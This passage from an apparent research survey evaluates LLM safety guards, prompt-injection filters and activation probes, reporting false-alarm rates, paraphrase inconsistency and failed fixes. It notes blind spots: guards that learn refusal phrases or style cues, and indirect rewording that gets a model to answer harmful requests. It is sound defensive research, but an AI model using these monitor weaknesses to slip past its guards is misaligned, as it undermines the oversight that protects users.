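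NotInject probably overstates how well this method works, because GPT-4o-mini wrote both the test sentences and the new training prompts from the same instructions. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) shows how much the source of the test prompts can matter. It tested filters on 600 harmless prompts written to resemble attacks and 872 harmless prompts about security, AI instructions and similar topics, taken from public collections. A filter with an F1 of 0.988 on ordinary test data flagged 48% of the specially written prompts and 31% of the public ones.

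Adding hard negatives modeled on the specially written prompts nearly eliminated false alarms on those prompts, but most of the false alarms on the public prompts remained. Adding more negatives of the same kind did not help. The natural next step would be to test negatives that resemble the public prompts, which Shire and Kim did not do.

Adjusting the filter's threshold could not solve the problem either. Without the added negatives, no threshold kept F1 at 0.95 or higher while flagging at most 10% of the public prompts. In one training run, the filter was confidently wrong about 32% of all the harmless test prompts, giving them scores of 0.9 or higher.

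General-purpose guards tend to do better on NotInject, and *Safety Reconstructed* reports no false alarms for its own guard, LLaDA-Guard. But a guard can also do well on NotInject by flagging very little. In Li and Liu's tests, Llama Guard 3 classified 99.7% of NotInject prompts correctly but caught only 28% of attacks.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report from the company Astroware AI, applies matched pairs on a much larger scale. Its developers divided harm into narrow categories and generated harmless counterparts with the same topic and vocabulary. For example, requests about committing arson share words such as "accelerant" with requests about investigating fires. The full dataset has 1.26 million examples in 46 languages, and each language appears in both harmful and harmless examples so that language does not become a cue.

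The smallest HaloGuard, with 0.8 billion parameters, caught an average of 90.5% of harmful prompts on seven benchmarks and flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. Its average F1 was higher than that of guards with up to 27 billion parameters. Those guards also differ from HaloGuard in their base models and the rest of their training data, so the comparison doesn't show how much the pairs contributed.

### Training for consistent verdicts

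A developer can also train a guard to give the same verdict on different wordings without labelling any of them. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, did this for six guards that check responses. A language model paraphrased each response, and training then pulled the guard's scores for all the versions towards one target:

loss = (1/n) · Σ |pᵢ − p̂|

Here pᵢ is the guard's probability that version i is safe, n is the number of versions, and p̂ is the target.

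Suppose a guard gives five versions of a response safety scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.95. It considers the first three unsafe, but the average is 0.55, so training it towards the average would teach it to pass all five. Pinneri and Louizos instead choose a target based on how the scores are skewed. If the scores trail off towards the safe end, as they do here, they use the 25th percentile, which is 0.3 in this example. If the scores trail off towards the unsafe end, they use the 75th percentile. Otherwise they use roughly the 40th.

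They measured how often the guard gave at least one paraphrase a different verdict from the original response. They calculated this rate separately for responses the guard had confidently called safe, confidently called unsafe or been unsure about, then averaged the three rates.

| Guard | Verdicts changed, before | Verdicts changed, after | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
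| Llama Guard 3 8B | 44.5% | 24.7% | 72.5% | 74.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 50.9% | 18.2% | 68.7% | 72.0% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 27.9% | 9.1% | 80.8% | 82.9% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 28.4% | 15.2% | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8% | 15.7% | 47.7% | 49.1% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0% | 6.5% | 48.0% | 49.1% |

All six guards became more consistent, and five became slightly more accurate on BeaverTails. After training, ShieldGemma 2B was the most consistent guard but still got about half of BeaverTails wrong. The method uses no labels, so it can't identify which of a guard's conflicting verdicts is correct. If a guard passes most versions of a harmful response and catches one, training will tend to make it pass that one too.

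The gains carried over only partly to unfamiliar styles, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. All six guards changed their verdicts less often on responses they had confidently classified as unsafe, but three changed their verdicts more often on responses they had confidently classified as safe.

Some of the paraphrases also seem to change the meaning. One pair is "Don't let anyone in" and "Prevent any unauthorized access", but only the first would keep out authorized people. A guard trained on such pairs could learn to ignore important differences in meaning.

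### Fixes that failed for activation probes

Fomin tried to make activation probes work on unseen datasets without collecting new kinds of examples. On Llama-3.1-8B, the original probe correctly classified 81.8% of prompts from datasets left out of its training. The table shows how much each remedy changed accuracy on unseen datasets. Fomin tested the last remedy on Gemma-3-27B and the others on Llama.

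| Remedy | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training | +0.4 |
| Removing 16 directions that identify datasets | −1.75 |
| Giving small datasets more weight | −1.0 |
| The same, with a milder adjustment | −0.5 |
| Giving each type of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balancing harmful and harmless examples | 0.0 or −0.1, depending on the method |
| Switching off 22 shortcut features | +0.7 |

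None of these comes close to eliminating the gap between familiar and unfamiliar datasets, which is 8.4 AUROC points on Llama. Fomin did not try every setting, so a better-tuned version might help somewhat more.

Adversarial training adds a second classifier that predicts which dataset a prompt came from, and trains the main network to make that prediction impossible. Its effects were unstable, with accuracy rising by 13 points on one dataset and falling by 9 on another. Removing the directions in the activations that identify datasets had even more uneven effects, raising accuracy by 21 points on LLMail, a set of attacks hidden in emails, but lowering it by 34 on InjecAgent. Information about the dataset partly overlaps with information about harm in these activations, but both methods assume that the two are separate.

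Reweighting also can't create a combination of style and label that is missing from the data. If every prompt in a dataset is malicious, the dataset's style appears only with the malicious label, however much weight each prompt gets. To balance such a dataset, a developer would need new examples, such as harmless emails in the format of the attack emails. Fomin did not test this, and Karne did not retrain any probes.

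There is some evidence that balanced data would help probes. Schwarz's probes separated legitimate requests from harmful ones on the same topic much better after training on labelled pairs. In *SafetyPairs* (2025), linear probes trained on unsafe images and edited, safe versions of them also did better than probes trained on unrelated safe and unsafe images. The training sets had only 2 to 32 images per class, so the advantage may shrink with more data.

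### Finding and filling the gaps

A developer has to know that a style matters before they can balance it across both labels. The token test in InjecGuard finds suspicious words automatically, but it can't find a cue such as bluntness or persuasion, which no single token carries. A model can also learn a combination of cues. The model trained with SecAlign, for example, apparently learned the combination of trigger words and text about security.

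Some gaps in training data are easy to fill once a developer has found them. For example, a developer could break the link between refusals and the unharmful label in WildGuardMix by adding refusal sentences to harmful responses and keeping the harmful label. Feng and colleagues did not retrain a guard on such responses.

Other gaps in the training data are harder to fill. To stop Latent Guard from only detecting refusals, a developer needs harmful requests that the watched model answers. Mishra and colleagues followed the original method for adding such requests, but the models answered almost none of the standard harmful requests. For 14 of 15 models, at least 95% of the harmful examples were still requests the model refused. Rewording can produce the missing examples, since Gemma answered far more of Karne's requests when they were worded indirectly.

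Rewording doesn't work for every kind of harm. Karne started with 714 requests and dropped 67, including 29 that the rewriting model refused to handle, most of them about biology. Some requests have no milder version because what they ask for is harmful however it is worded. The retraining results cover only two text guards and single-turn requests in English, so it is unclear whether the same approach would work for a transcript monitor that relies on an agent's claim of success.
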